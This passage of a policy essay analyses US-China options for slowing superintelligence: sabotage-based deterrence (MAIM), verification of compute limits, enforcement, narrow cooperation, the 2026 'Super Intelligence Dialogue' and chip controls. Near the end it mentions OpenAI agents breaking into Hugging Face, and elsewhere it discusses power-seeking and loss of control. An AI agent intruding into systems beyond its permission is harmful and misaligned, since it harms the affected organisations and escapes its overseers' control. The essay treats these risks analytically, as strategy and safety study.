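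To keep the threat limited, they advise governments to put data centres far from cities, so that bombing one would kill few people, and not to protect them so heavily that the protection looks like preparation for a bid for dominance. They also advise governments to tell each other which kinds of AI work would provoke an attack.

### Knowing when to act

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of such work is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers. Rivals would have to notice this in time and tell it apart from ordinary work.

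AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two mistakes American spies could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a superintelligence project, leading the United States to attack without cause. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials even though they were watching China's chip supply closely. Spying on a project also looks much like stealing from it. And a government that wanted to avoid sabotage would have a strong reason to spread false information about its progress.

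MIRI, a research institute that would rather prevent advanced AI than manage a contest over it, objects to the line in *Refining MAIM* (2025). An AI fleet doing its own research may be so close to superintelligence that nobody has time to respond. A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. If AI does 60 percent of a company's research this spring and 65 percent by summer, that increase alone would not justify bombing the company's data centre.

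Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about threats in general, but it helps less with AI research, because the step from 60 to 65 percent is far less obvious than a blackout across half the country.

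Inspections would make the line easier to monitor, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage could give governments the leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, since a government needs to see its rival's projects before it can credibly threaten the dangerous ones. Ordinary espionage could partly solve this problem, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI. But one country would probably learn more than the other. AI Frontiers expects American companies to be easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, although American analysts can study China's open-weight models.

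### Whether sabotage would be enough

Even a well-timed attack might only delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice tampering and go back to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. A few games are weak evidence, but they suggest that sabotage could become a routine part of racing.

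Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined government. A country that gives in to the threat loses its project, and so does one that ignores the threat and is attacked. If a project has a 10 percent chance of surviving sabotage, and failing would leave the country no worse off than stopping, the country might as well try. To deter it, failure must leave it worse off than stopping by more than a ninth of the value of success, counting wasted money and the danger of war. When success means dominating the world, losing some data centres may not be a big enough loss. The threat would then have to include punishment beyond the AI project, which could turn a limited conflict into a large one.

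Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a government that refused to stop. Such a government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and would reveal its intentions by refusing every demand for inspection. A threat aimed at one especially dangerous method might also push it towards a safer one. These are reasons to expect a slower race, which has some value, but not the assured malfunction that MAIM's name implies.

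Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that improving security could make secret sabotage of AI projects ineffective. Future projects may use many AIs to find and repair their own weaknesses, and even countries at war have rarely managed cyberattacks with a severe effect on a chosen target. If sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only option left, and a government might fire them because it mistakenly believed a dangerous training run was under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect better algorithms and chips to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so deterrence could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently.

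The scheme also depends on shared beliefs. A government that doesn't think superintelligence is possible won't expect anyone to attack a data centre over it. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis doubt that governments have the foresight to act against a racing rival. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also stress that AI deterrence differs from nuclear deterrence, where everyone knows what the weapon does. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many American national security analysts already understand the danger and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. That may be true of analysts, but Trump, who would have to order or anticipate an attack, has called the companies' warnings a hoax.

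Hendrycks and Khoja say that many critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring, such as poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs. They are right about false alarms, since a government could bomb a data centre by mistake even if MAIM had never been proposed. Their argument is less convincing about the advice to leave data centres exposed, because a company that followed it would make its weights easier to steal, and a country that followed it alone would make itself easier to sabotage without gaining any deterrence.

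Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether deterrence would reduce the risk of disaster. It could give safety researchers more time, but each government might train its AI to defeat a powerful human enemy. That training could encourage the power-seeking that safety researchers fear.

### What an agreement could limit

An agreement would try to achieve the same restraint with each side's consent. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a purely voluntary moratorium, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. The difficulty depends on what the agreement covers:

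| Limit | What inspectors could check | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Chips, electricity use and records of what the chips did | Split a run among several small sites |
| Automated AI research | How much computing power AI agents use to work on AI | Describe the research as ordinary software work |
| Release without testing | Test results and the released model | Use the model in secret and never release it |

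Large training runs are the easiest to check because they need so many chips that the sites are hard to hide. Biden's export rule and China's draft both included a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip might perform about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days, and 10,000 would take more than nine months. A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a city. Washington now requires a licence when Chinese companies rent more than 750 chips abroad. A country could hide 750 chips in an office building, but they would take over ten years to reach the threshold.

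Katzke and Futerman expect satellites and similar methods to reveal the construction of the largest data centres. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices in the chips could add information about how a country used those centres. No single check needs to be excellent if several are used together. Suppose that in a given year satellites have a 50 percent chance of exposing a secret project, chip records 40 percent and whistleblowers 30 percent. If the chances are independent, the project escapes all three only 21 percent of the time. A government good at hiding things would probably defeat several checks at once, so the real chance of escape would be higher.

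A compute limit also becomes less useful over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 five years from now. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect a larger number of ordinary companies. Rendall and colleagues think widely available hardware will eventually be enough for superintelligence. If so, inspectors could learn little by counting chips.

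### A superintelligence project or the next product?

Inspections can also fail because an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promises may see military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman take this point from research on arms control by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think it is a main reason why arms control is so rare. In another study, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that treaties have the best chance when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and when the technology isn't used throughout a country's armed forces and economy.

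AI in general fails both tests, and Katzke and Futerman concede that a treaty covering all of it is unlikely to work. They think a superintelligence project would pass, because it would need the very largest data centres and hospitals and factories would not yet depend on the system being built. A country could also keep the chips that run its military AI in separate buildings, so that inspectors would have no reason to visit them. They warn, however, that the project would be harder to recognise if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

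But ordinary commercial progress may lead to superintelligence by small steps. Suppose a company's customers want a model that writes better software, so the company trains one. Its researchers then use that model to build a better one for the same customers. According to Amodei, AI was already writing most of the code at major AI companies in June 2026. MIRI adds that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can add abilities after training by giving the model better tools. The company might therefore build something dangerous without starting a project that an inspector would recognise as different from the last one.

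The objection is more convincing than the claim here. Inspectors can tell a huge training run from a hospital's scheduling software, but OpenAI's next product and the first stage of a superintelligence project would use the same buildings, chips and researchers, so inspectors could measure a project's size much more easily than its purpose. An agreement would therefore have to limit the largest commercial models too. Its signatories would have to give up more than Katzke and Futerman suggest, though it might still be possible to verify.

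MIRI reaches a similar conclusion about deterrence but suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments could monitor these activities more easily, but they would have to delay some of AI's benefits.

### When a country cheats

The Soviet Union hid a vast biological weapons programme after promising to have none, so a signed agreement on AI would not be enough by itself. Its safety would depend on how much a country could gain by cheating before it was caught. If inspectors need three months to find a secret project and AI is advancing at today's pace, the cheat gains about three months of progress. A rival that started seven months ahead could then resume its own work with most of its lead. But if automated research has made progress ten times faster, the cheat gains two and a half years of progress at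 today's pace in those three months, so an inspection system that was good enough before AI took over AI research could be useless afterwards.

Countries that detect a violation have to respond to it. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think rational governments would rarely need such threats, because the danger of a renewed race would be enough to make them comply. This follows if the countries are in a trust dilemma and both leaders know it, but a new president or general secretary might believe otherwise.

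Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect enforcement to need strong penalties, perhaps even for fairly small violations, but find few concrete proposals for them. They mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. But Washington already restricts chip sales to China, one of its most obvious sanctions, so it would have to threaten something else or promise to lift those restrictions. If sanctions failed, the country harmed by the violation might turn to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and regard deterrence as a natural route to agreements that governments can enforce. However, a few years of mutual sabotage could leave nobody in Beijing or Washington willing to negotiate.

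### Cooperation that doesn't slow anyone down

The two governments could cooperate on narrower problems without settling the broader questions. Neither wants a terrorist to build a biological weapon with help from an American or Chinese model. They could agree on how to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, or warn each other when AI agents break into foreign computers. Cheating would be less tempting than under a moratorium, because a country that ignored a warning about a break-in at its own hospitals would mostly hurt itself.

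Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail. No government benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for preventing it. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and it didn't need a treaty or much trust to do so.

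AI safety methods may be harder to share than missile locks. A lock doesn't make a missile more powerful, but a technique that makes an AI follow instructions reliably could also make it a better weapon. Sharing an incident report might reveal how capable a company's unreleased agents are. Governments would probably be more willing to share the results of biological tests than their best training methods.

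Narrow cooperation also would not remove the reasons for a race. Two countries could exchange incident reports every week while both built superintelligence as fast as possible. Such cooperation would help a later slowdown mainly in practical ways, because officials who had already checked each other's reports would know whom to call and what to ask for.

### The September dialogue and what followed

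There was modest hope for an agreement in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' coming meeting. Its full headline did not rule out that the two would slow down AI.

On 25 September, after the meeting, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but the Chinese statement of 26 September referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The difference may matter less than it seems, because within days Trump ordered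 federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

The American and Chinese governments planned their next exchange for no later than November. Washington announced further chip restrictions three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that month. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after the meeting, but these are still vague. As of early December, the two governments do not appear to have published any limit on training or automated research, or any plan for inspections.

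This cooperation is narrow so far, but an incident channel could still be valuable in a crisis. If a swarm of American agents broke into Chinese hospitals the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would need to know within hours whether it was an accident or an attack. The channel would help only if American officials knew the answer, and they would depend on the company running the agents to tell them.

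### Suspicion in China

Chinese commentators had already interpreted the American debate with hostility. On 16 September, in the state-run Global Times, Qi said that Amodei's call for a slowdown and the Republican refusal of one both reflected a wish to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the safety warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

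OpenAI's training pauses in August and September showed that Ma was wrong about the companies, at least in the short run. Li's explanation also fits poorly with a plan under which Anthropic would lose research time. But the suspicion of containment has a basis in Amodei's own writing, since he expects his plan's measures against China to widen the American lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that agreeing to the plan would mean accepting second place.

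It is hard to know how widely the government shares this view, because a state newspaper chooses experts who suit its argument. On 14 September, reporters asked the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about the slowdown, and he was more careful. He criticised fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and called for open, inclusive development, but in the remarks Qi reports he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. In a speech in July, Xi had asked for measures against loss of control, so Beijing can object to Amodei's terms without denying the danger.

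### Chip controls, the lead and the price of a deal

Chip controls could both help and hinder an agreement. They leave fewer advanced chips in China for inspectors to count, and they give Washington something to offer in negotiations. But they also make Beijing less likely to believe that a proposed limit is about safety, and they encourage China to build its own chips, which would not contain any location tracker that Congress required in American ones. Verification would then depend on China agreeing to put monitoring devices in Huawei's chips, as well as on the United States letting Chinese inspectors examine Nvidia's.

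An American lead has similarly mixed effects on the chances of an agreement. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to negotiate from strength, and a country that is well ahead can tolerate slower detection of cheating. But China has little reason to sign a treaty that keeps it permanently behind, and a confident American government may see little reason to offer better terms. In 1946 the United States proposed to give up its atomic bombs only after an international system of control was in place, and the Soviet Union, which had no bombs yet, refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. This history suggests that the stronger side has to offer the weaker one something better than staying behind. It doesn't prove that China must catch up first, because Stalin had other reasons to refuse, including his dislike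 of foreign inspectors.

Chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer China. It could relax its chip controls in stages as China opened its largest data centres to inspectors, and tighten them again if the inspections stopped. This would deliberately narrow the American lead, which advocates of racing would oppose, and chips already delivered would be hard to get back. China's response to the offer would show whether Beijing objects to any slowdown or only to one it sees as containment. The president will be less able to make such an offer if the pending defence bill lets Congress block chip licences for China.
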